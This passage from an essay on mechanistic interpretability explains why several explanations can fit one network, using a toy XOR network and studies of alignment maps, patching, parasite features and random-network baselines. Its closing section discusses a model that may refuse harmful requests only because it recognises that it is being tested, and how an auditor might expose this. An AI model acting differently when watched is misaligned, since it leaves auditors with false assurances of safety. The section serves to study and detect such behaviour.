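Both readings predict every answer, so both have an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, but only the count predicts the exact output. The states (1, 0) and (2, 0) have the same gate values but outputs of 1 and 2, so no formula that uses only the gates can predict both.

These readings don't conflict, because OR means that the count is at least one and AND means that the excess is at least one. The gates are enough to explain the answer, but explaining the number behind it requires the count. Differences between readings are more serious in other cases, such as those found by Méloux and colleagues, where the readings assign different logic to the same units.

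The test does rule out the algorithm "x1 without x2, or x2 without x1", which has to distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1). With (1, 0) as the base, copying the variable "x1 without x2" from the source (0, 1) changes the algorithm's answer to 0, while copying it from (1, 0) itself leaves the answer at 1. But the network has the same hidden state for both sources, so it must give the same answer both times, whatever part of the state we copy. No alignment map for this layer, however complicated, can make the algorithm match the network.

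### When every algorithm fits

This argument works only because the network merges two inputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if a network merges none, and the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for the task passes. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can (the list may be infinite).
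2. The network is injective at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that produces it.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

To see how the proof works, we bring back the unused unit h3 = ReLU(x1). The inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) then have the hidden states (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 1), respectively. Suppose the alignment map rewrites these states as (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2), (3, 3, 3) and (4, 4, 4). Each number in a rewritten state identifies the whole input, so it also determines any variable computed from the input. We assign the first number to "x1 without x2" and the second to "x2 without x1", and leave the third unassigned.

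We can now repeat the test that this algorithm failed. The base (1, 0) has the list (3, 3, 3), and copying the first number from (0, 1) gives (2, 3, 3). The algorithm returns 0. Since (2, 3, 3) never occurs in a normal run, we can choose which hidden state it stands for. We pick an unused state with an output of 0, such as (0, 0, 5). If a swap should give 1, we pick a state such as (1, 0, 5). Continuing like this makes the algorithm pass every test, even though the output does not depend on h3 and the network never computes "x1 without x2".

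The codes require injectivity, because a code can't distinguish two inputs that share a hidden state. The argument extends to infinitely many texts because a single real number can hold a code for any of them. Swapping also produces only countably many new lists, while each answer has a continuous region of hidden states, so there are always enough unused states. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights are almost surely injective at each layer, and Nikolaou and colleagues prove a similar guarantee after training.

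The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as a form of extreme overfitting because it requires perfect knowledge of the hidden states and of how the network responds to them.

### Matching an algorithm to an untrained model

They therefore tested how well learned maps perform in practice. For the non-linear maps, they used small reversible networks similar in design to i-RevNet.

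In one task, a network receives four short lists of numbers, a, b, c and d, and must output whether "a equals b" and "c equals d" are both true or both false. With linear maps, an algorithm that computes the two comparisons separately matched the first two layers well, but its accuracy dropped substantially in the third. With non-linear maps, its accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers. Whether the network appears to have combined the comparisons by the third layer therefore depends on the choice of map. The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

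Not every algorithm could be matched in practice. An algorithm that copies *a* and does everything else in the final step stayed at around 50% with every type of map. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, the non-linear map fitted more than 99% of them, so it probably had too little capacity to fit the full set.

In the indirect-object task, the algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. With a non-linear map, the algorithm reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on randomly initialised Pythia models of all four sizes tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models had learned nothing, so the map must have learned to produce the right names.

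Random models can't do the task, so they don't satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption. They can still score 100% because the score counts only runs with a swap, and the map determines which hidden state each swap produces.

In Sutter and colleagues' main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When they used different names for training and testing, they could no longer match the algorithm to the random 410-million-parameter model, but the trained version still matched perfectly with a non-linear map and fairly well with a linear one. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model implements an algorithm if the test reuses names from training, and much better evidence if it doesn't. This comparison involved only one size of model.

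### What linear maps assume

Restricting the map to rotations or other linear functions makes the test harder to pass. Sutter and colleagues show the benefit with networks they had trained to use a known algorithm. Let p, q and r each be true or false. The formulas "(p and q) or (q and r)" and "q and (p or r)" always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps.

When the researchers trained a network's second layer to hold the steps of the first formula, a linear map matched that formula perfectly and the other only about 75% of the time. When they trained the layer to hold the steps of the second formula instead, a linear map matched the first about 65% of the time. With non-linear maps, the difference between the formulas almost disappeared in both cases, so linear maps could identify the right algorithm but non-linear ones couldn't.

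Using only linear maps assumes that the network stores each variable along fixed directions, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. If the network stores a variable in some other way, a linear map may miss it, so a low score does not show that the variable is absent. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use clearly non-linear representations. It adds that, at the time, nobody knew of a non-linear variable with a causal role in a pretrained large language model. This makes linear maps a sensible first choice for language models, but the lack of examples may partly be because most researchers look with linear tools.

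Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100% from the start of training. They think this intuitively favours linear representations but say they can't justify the intuition formally.

### The dispute over patching a direction

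Linear maps can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how copying a single direction from one run to another can change the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. If v is a direction of length 1, the new hidden state is

h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)·v

The problem arises when v mixes a disconnected direction with a dormant one. A disconnected direction differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output. A dormant direction can affect the output but has the same value for both inputs.

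The XOR network with the unused unit h3 shows this. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the states (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and the output is 1 for both. Here h3 is disconnected and h2 is dormant, so copying either one from (1, 0) to (0, 1) leaves the output at 1. But copying the mixed direction (0, 1, 1)/√2 changes the state to (1, 0.5, 0.5) and the output to 0, because it puts part of the difference in h3 into h2. Someone who saw only this result might think they had found a variable that the network uses to tell the two inputs apart.

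Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. It appeared to carry information about the order of the names, although it was in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute very little. They argue that almost any MLP layer between two components that pass information to each other is likely to contain such a direction, and consider it implausible that all these layers use the information. They also found a direction for name order in the model's running state, and further experiments on the model's components supported that one. So they don't reject the method, but want evidence beyond a change in the output.

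To check a result, they remove the part of the direction that the next layer ignores and copy only the rest. If the effect becomes much smaller, they call the original result an illusion. In the XOR example the effect disappears, because the two inputs differ only in h3.

Wu and colleagues, several of whom had helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that hidden states naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a genuine variable will often have a part that fails this check. They use a toy network from Makelov and colleagues, which turns the input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs 2·h2 + h3. The third unit carries x to the output. If x is 1 and we copy the third unit from a run in which x is 5, the output becomes 5. The third unit's direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that the next layer ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and copying along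 that direction instead gives an output of only 1.8.

This counterexample depends on the length of the remaining direction. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescales it to length 1, which they expect to widen the gap. But rescaling gives an output of 5, the same as before, so the third unit passes the check. Their general point about geometry may still hold for other networks.

Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 experiment is more convincing. The directions that Makelov and colleagues found in the MLP layers had an interchange-intervention accuracy of 0% to 4.2%, while GPT-2 got 91.6% of the sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had relied on how far the scores of the two names moved, but the scores can move a lot without changing which name scores higher. Wu and colleagues report accuracies of around 85% in their work on another model, and regard 4% as a failure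 to find anything.

They also see the toy network as an example of several algorithms in one network. A calculation such as x − x + x returns x, and we can describe how it copies the input in two ways. Either the first two terms cancel and the last x is the copy, or the last two terms cancel and the first x is the copy.

Part of the disagreement is about what an intervention should explain. Copying the mixed direction in the XOR network correctly shows what the network would do in the state (1, 0.5, 0.5). But h2 is 0 in both original runs, so the result can't explain why the network gave either answer. When the goal is to trace a decision, Makelov and colleagues are right to ask whether the route was active in the original run.

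### Parasite features

Newer work suggests that the problem doesn't require disconnected or dormant directions. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider any two directions that the model uses independently, where one separates the inputs into two groups and the other changes the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can combine the two into an apparent variable if the groups are tight and well separated enough, relative to the movement along the output direction needed to change the answer. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions.

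To demonstrate this, they invented a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which a sentence about a man takes a singular verb and a sentence about a woman takes a plural one ("the woman next to the counter are"). They still found a map in Pythia-1B under which changing the subject's gender strongly shifted the model towards the verb the rule requires. The map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates.

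That rule is implausible, but the same thing can happen with a plausible one. In 27 + 64 = 91, the ones digits add to 11, so we carry a one, while 18 + 11 involves no carry. If a model has a variable for the carry, copying its value from the second sum to the first should change 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but a search using the slightly more flexible map found one that worked well.

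Several checks suggest that the model doesn't use it:

- The direction that separates sums with and without a carry is perpendicular to the one that shifts the answer by 10. For ordinary agreement between singular or plural subjects and their verbs, the two directions can line up.
- Deleting both coordinates reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%.
- The same kind of map could use the carry to shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which no sensible method of addition would do.

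Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the model might compensate for the deletion, so the small drop in accuracy isn't conclusive. The checks show that this variable is probably a product of the map, even though it passes the usual test, but they don't show that Llama adds without a carry.

### Do two networks use the same algorithm?

Different networks can also learn different algorithms for the same task. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues studied small networks trained on modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2. They described two algorithms that place the numbers around a circle. "Clock" adds the angles of the two numbers being summed, while "Pizza" starts from the average of their points on the circle.

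Comparing two networks normally means working out each one's algorithm first. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to skip that step. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

By this standard, the two readings of the XOR network aren't equivalent. Any network that holds the count and the excess also holds OR and AND, but the reverse isn't true. The network 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) also computes XOR. Its first hidden unit is 1 when both inputs are 0, and 0 otherwise, so we can read OR from it. But the unit has the same value for counts of one and two, so it can't hold the count.

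Sun and Toneva test whether two models use the same algorithm. Nobody can examine every possible implementation of an algorithm, so they sample some by altering parts of a model that lie outside its circuit for the task, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then check whether the model's hidden states are closer to those of its altered version or to those of the other model, measuring closeness by how well a linear map can convert one set of states into the other. If both models use the same algorithm, the altered version and the other model should each be closer about half the time.

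The test makes this comparison once from each model's side in every round. If s is the number of times a model's own altered version is closer and n is the number of rounds, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

One hundred rounds produce 200 comparisons. The score is 1 if the model's own version is closer in 100 of them and 0 if it is closer in all 200. However, the score can also be 1 when the models are easy to tell apart, if a model's own version is always closer from one side and never from the other.

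Sun and Toneva first tried the test on models whose algorithms they knew. Each model had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. Models with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected how similar the algorithms were.

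They then compared language models on the indirect-object task. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 Small and Medium use one circuit and that Pythia models of different sizes use another. The results were consistent with this, with average scores of 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds more widely, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one, such as Pythia-2.8B.

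A third experiment compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech. The score was 0.48 for all tokens together. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend mostly on grammar, but not for articles or prepositions.

Sun and Toneva also prove limits on how much hidden states can reveal about algorithms. Let D be the distance between two interpretations, measured by how far apart their implementations are, and let r be the dissimilarity of the two models' hidden states. Then, under their assumptions,

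(r − e) / (L + 1) ≤ D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + r + e + 2ω

Here e combines the difference between the models' outputs with the error from using linear maps to convert hidden states into outputs and back. L measures how strongly a small change in a circuit can affect the hidden states, and ω measures how much relevant information about the circuit is missing from the hidden states. Each κ is the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation.

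The lower limit means that very different hidden states are evidence of different algorithms if e and L are small. The upper limit is useful only if the κ values are small too. A vague interpretation such as "computes XOR somehow" has many dissimilar implementations, so similar hidden states are weak evidence about whether two models share it.

The test also relies on a previously found circuit to determine which parts of a model can safely be altered. Since several circuits can qualify as the circuit for the same task, choosing a different one could change the score. Although Sun and Toneva don't have to name the algorithm, they still have to decide which parts of the network carry it out.

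## How can the set of explanations be narrowed, and is a single one needed?

Researchers can narrow the set of explanations by adding tests or by restricting the kinds of explanation they accept, but neither guarantees that only one will be left. Often they don't need to narrow it to one. Several explanations serve equally well if they all lead to the same answer to the question being asked, though in a safety audit the answers may differ.

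*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later paper by Méloux and other colleagues, gives two reasons why several explanations can fit a network. The first is underspecification, where the evidence is insufficient to choose between them, and the paper recommends restricting the allowed explanations. The second is overdetermination, where the network has several routes to the output, each sufficient by itself, and the paper recommends running more targeted interventions.

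### More inputs and more tasks

On the four binary inputs, the original XOR network behaves as if it computed the difference between its inputs. One more input, (0.5, 0.5), rules out this explanation, because the network outputs 1 and the difference is 0. *Dead Salmons* proves more generally that if we keep only the explanations that answer every question exactly, adding questions can shrink the set but never enlarge it. Adding tasks helps in the same way, because a claim about what a unit represents has to fit every task that uses the unit.

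Testing more inputs can't separate explanations that differ only in what happens inside the network. The three-unit version of the XOR network outputs h1 + h3 − 4·h2, where h3 is a copy of h1. Because h1 and h3 are equal for every input, testing inputs can't show whether the answer comes from h1 with h2 or from h3 with h2.

### Values from other inputs

That network had five explanations in terms of circuits and logic gates, and all five pass the test of setting everything outside the circuit to zero. Copying values from another input is a harder test. For the input (0, 0), every unit is 0. Replacing either h1 or h3 with its value for (1, 0), which is 1, raises the network's output to 1.

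| Circuit | Meaning of h1 | Meaning of h3 | Predicted answer after copying h1 | Predicted answer after copying h3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | OR | Not in the circuit | 1 | 0 |
| h3 and h2 | Not in the circuit | OR | 0 | 1 |
| All three | OR | OR | 1 | 1 |
| All three | OR | AND | 1 | 0 |
| All three | AND | OR | 0 | 1 |
| The network's actual answer | | | 1 | 1 |

Only the third explanation is right both times, and it stays right for every other combination of copied values. *Dead Salmons* works through a similar example, in which two units copy one input, and also ends with a single circuit.

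Interpreting these units as counts also passes the test, but it is a more detailed version of the surviving explanation. A more serious limitation is that we knew which values to copy. In a large network, a redundant route may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose it. Flexible alignment maps can also let a wrong algorithm pass.

Interventions can be hard to interpret even when we carry them out correctly. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) warns that they systematically miss causes when several similar ones are present, as in the 9–0 vote. It also warns that A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A affecting C. In the original XOR network, changing the input from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises h1 from 0 to 2, and raising h1 alone from 0 to 2 changes the output. Yet the same input change leaves the output at 0, because it also changes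 h2. A researcher who tested each link separately could wrongly conclude that the input change alters the output.

### Repeated searches and transfer tests

Running a search many times and keeping only the recurring parts removes whatever depended on the random seed or the order of the search, but it can also remove something essential. In the three-unit network, some searches would return h1 and h2, and others h2 and h3. Only h2 recurs, and by itself it always outputs 0, which is right for only two of the four inputs. It would be better to report both circuits and say that either is enough, as *Dead Salmons* recommends for explanations that the evidence can't distinguish.

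A transfer test checks an explanation in a different setting from the one where researchers found it. This rules out explanations that fit only a particular sample, such as the alignment maps that stopped working on an untrained model when tested with new names. It can also show that two explanations differ less than they seem to, as when connections found with rare words helped almost as much with common words.

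When an explanation fails to transfer to a new setting, the result is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be wrong or the network may do the task differently there. Success does not rule out other explanations that transfer equally well, so both small circuits in the three-unit network remain possible.

### Comparison with a random network

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis reported activity related to the people's emotions, because it ran a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance. *Dead Salmons* proposes a similar check for interpretability, which is to run the same method on copies of the network with random weights. If k of B random copies score at least as well as the real network, the estimated probability of such a result by chance is

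p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

Twenty copies are enough for p to fall below 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

The researchers tried this with 100 random copies of BERT, an early language model from Google. Linear probes on the trained model separated positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those for the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

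The other layers may still contain this information. Much of it is already present in the words themselves, and random layers pass it on. Comparing the trained network with a random one rules out the claim that the trained layers must have computed it. The comparison doesn't help choose between two explanations that both fit the trained network better than the random one, and *Dead Salmons* calls it a low bar.

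### Preferring the simplest explanation

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish three meanings of simplicity: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently. A table of 1,000 numbers that follow a simple rule is long when written out, but a short program can generate it. Description length also depends on what the reader already knows. "The inputs add up to 1" is a shorter account of XOR than "OR but not AND" for someone who knows addition, but a longer one for someone who knows only logic gates.

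Even an agreed measure of simplicity can produce a tie. In the three-unit network, the circuit with h1 and h2 is exactly as simple as the one with h3 and h2. Swapping h1 and h3 changes nothing, so any preference that treats the two units alike must rank these circuits equally. Both are also simpler than the circuit with all three units, so choosing the simplest circuit would have eliminated the best explanation, the only one to survive the copying test.

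Besides simplicity, Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour explanations that are "hard to vary", an idea they take from the physicist David Deutsch. By their definition, no small edit to such an explanation improves the balance between accuracy and complexity. More than one explanation can meet this criterion. For example, both small circuits do if we judge accuracy only by the four answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value fruitfulness, which is success on data that weren't available when someone devised the explanation. That seems the most useful of their criteria for an auditor, but applying it requires new data.

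### Training networks that are easier to explain

Developers can also change the network. If they trained the three-unit network with a penalty for each unit, it would probably lose h1 or h3, leaving only one reading in terms of gates. The more common penalty on squared weights wouldn't have this effect, because replacing any ReLU unit with two copies whose incoming and outgoing weights are all divided by √2 changes neither the function nor the sum of squared weights.

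The evidence from trained networks is mixed. Teaching small networks several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations for each gate, but methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly associated with unique circuits. Training a layer to hold the steps of a chosen formula made that formula easy to identify with a linear map. But this approach can't explain a decision an existing model has made, because retraining produces a different model.

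### Stating the assumptions

An economist who estimates how much a training course raises wages has to assume something about the people who took it. For example, she might assume that without the course, they would have earned the same as people with the same education and work history who didn't take it. This is an identification assumption, a condition under which the data determine the answer. Economists normally state such assumptions so that others can challenge them.

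Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want interpretability researchers to do the same. They argue that papers often report a good score as if it established the cause. Their examples include:

| Method | Evidence usually reported | Assumption left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Copying a value changes the output | The effect follows the proposed route, and the circuit includes every route |
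| Sparse autoencoders | Strengthening a feature changes behaviour | The features are the model's own and have no smaller parts |
| Causal abstraction | The algorithm predicts the results of swaps | The search found a real match and didn't create one |
| Probing with ablation | Removing a concept changes behaviour | The concept is stored in one place, and the removal was complete |

They propose that researchers state in a paper's abstract whether it makes a causal claim and, if so, how it identifies the cause. In the main text, researchers would list their assumptions, test at least one of them or say what evidence would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. For the first circuit found for the indirect-object task, one assumption would be that patching doesn't activate a parallel route.

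Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. None had a test that could have shown an assumption to be false, though three had a partial check. Five treated a score as support for a causal claim without stating the necessary assumptions, and three more did so in part. The other two clearly separated scores from assumptions, and both were critiques of existing methods.

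Lin and Liu chose these ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so we can't use the results to estimate how common the problem is. They also report that none of 30 papers in a larger audit had a dedicated section, but the two coders in that audit read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which would rarely reveal one. The coders agreed on how much a paper disclosed in only 57% of cases.

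The proposal still seems sensible and would take little effort. One objection is that researchers would copy standard wording without thinking, which Lin and Liu hope reviewers would notice. Another is that a list of assumptions comes too late to settle the most important choice. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* argues that researchers must define their variables before any causal analysis, and that this step is a matter of judgement. For the XOR network, they have to decide whether to look for gates or counts. Stating that choice lets others try a different one, though it doesn't justify the choice.

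### Does there have to be one right explanation?

Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict and control a model. *Dead Salmons* takes this view and makes it precise. The researcher chooses a set of questions about the network, a class of allowed explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = the average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q) over the chosen questions q

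Once those choices are fixed, it is a matter of fact which explanations have the lowest error. If only one does, the explanation is unique. In the three-unit network, three circuits share the lowest error when the questions concern only inputs and outputs, but only one has it when the questions include copied values. Uniqueness therefore depends on the questions as well as the network. A researcher could choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, so the paper asks researchers to report their choices.

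Realists hold that the network itself contains an explanation for researchers to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation only to reproduce the network's outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires its intermediate steps to match the network's own, layer by layer. But they accept that the best explanation for a particular person depends on the concepts they already have, the precision they need and what they want to do. For example, a regulator who wants a guarantee needs more detail than an engineer making a rough adjustment.

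The realist and pragmatist positions are closer than they first appear. A realist can believe in one true mechanism and still accept several useful descriptions of it. *Dead Salmons* points out that a realist also needs evidence that singles out the true mechanism, so realism doesn't remove the problem of identifiability. The two positions differ mainly when no available test separates two mechanisms. A realist thinks at most one is correct, while a pragmatist may see no need to choose. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary for predicting or controlling a network but matters for understanding it.

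Pluralists accept several explanations, often because the explanations describe different levels. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes, the algorithm it uses and how it physically carries out that algorithm. The XOR network returns 1 if exactly one input is 1. Its algorithm is to check that OR is true and AND is false, and a computer carries this out by multiplying and adding particular numbers. All three descriptions are true. Pluralism is less convincing when the explanations are at the same level. If one explanation is that h3 stands for OR and another is that it stands for AND, they contradict each other even if we call them two perspectives.

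### Rivals and translations

Philosophers of science call it underdetermination when the evidence fits more than one theory. Sometimes new evidence rules out some of the theories but still leaves more than one. In 1610 Galileo saw that Venus goes through a full set of phases, which ruled out Ptolemy's system, in which the planets circle the earth. But it didn't rule out Tycho Brahe's, in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles the earth.

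In other cases, no observation could decide between the rival explanations. Newton believed in absolute rest, but his laws predict the same observations whether the solar system as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant speed in a straight line. These two accounts are rivals because they can't both be true.

Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics also make the same predictions, but they are better described as translations. For a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, the Lagrangian version uses position x and velocity v:

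L = ½mv² − ½kx²

The Hamiltonian version uses position and momentum p:

H = p²/(2m) + ½kx²

Both versions lead to the same law of motion, in which mass times acceleration equals −kx. We can get from the first to the second by setting p = mv and H = pv − L, and back by setting v = p/m. Every statement about momentum in one version becomes a statement about velocity in the other, so the translation loses no information. It needs extra care in systems where momentum doesn't determine velocity. Not everyone regards the two versions as fully equivalent. The philosopher Jill North has argued that they attribute different amounts of structure to the world.

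The same test for explanations of a network is whether the intermediate steps of each can be worked out from those of the other. On the four binary inputs, the count and gate readings of the XOR network pass this test in both directions. The count determines whether OR and AND are true, and the two gates together determine the count, which is 0 if neither is true, 1 if only OR is, and 2 if both are. Once someone copies values between runs, the count can be 1 or 2 while both gates stay the same, so the gates are a less detailed version of the count, but the two readings still don't conflict.

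The formulas "(p and q) or (q and r)" and "q and (p or r)" are logically equivalent, but neither formula's intermediate steps can always be worked out from the other's. If q is false, both steps of the first formula are false whether or not "p or r" is true. If q and "p or r" are both true, the steps of the second formula don't determine whether p, r or both are true. The two formulas are therefore competing claims about which steps a network takes.

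Real disputes can be harder to classify. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two studies that gave conflicting explanations of what appeared to be the same model performing the same task. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, report that a third study found that both sides were partly correct but that their results weren't comparable because their methods differed. Researchers therefore need a common set of tests before they can tell whether two explanations are rivals.

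### When does it matter which explanation is right?

Narrowing the explanations to one matters if the remaining ones give different answers to a question that someone will rely on. Suppose an online form has two tick boxes, and the XOR network accepts the form if exactly one is ticked. Someone who wants to predict its decisions can use either the explanation based on logic gates or the one based on counting ticks, because both are right about all four possible inputs. Further research into which is correct might be interesting, but it wouldn't change any prediction about the form.

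A circuit that is wrong about the interior of the three-unit network can be harmless if it is only used to predict the network's answers. The circuit of h1 with h2 and the circuit of h3 with h2 both match those answers on all four forms. But if an engineer trusts the first circuit and removes h1 to disable the behaviour, the network will still give the right answer to every form. Similarly, a dangerous ability could remain in a language model after a developer deletes one circuit to remove it.

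Having more than one possible explanation is also a problem for prediction, as in a safety audit. Suppose a model refuses all 1,000 of an auditor's requests for help with making weapons. It may recognise dangerous requests, or it may recognise when someone is testing it. If the requests were a random sample of those the model will receive, 1,000 refusals would put the failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But they are test requests, and both explanations predict a refusal whenever the model can tell that it is being tested, so another 10,000 similar tests wouldn't distinguish between them.

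Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that explanations based only on behaviour are inadequate for high-stakes uses, because there are too many possible inputs to check and the model might be deceptive. Examining the model's internals helps but doesn't remove the difficulty. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) warns that interventions can support causal claims without necessarily predicting how a model will behave. It adds that current studies often can't verify predictions about unseen examples.

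The auditor should therefore look for cases in which the two explanations predict different behavior. She could disguise the requests as ordinary use, or find the part of the hidden state that seems to register a test and overwrite it with values from ordinary conversations. If the model then starts to comply, that is strong evidence against the first explanation. If it still refuses, that is some evidence for the first explanation, though the model may have another way to detect the test. An auditor who can't rule out the second explanation should assume that the refusals may stop once the model is in use.
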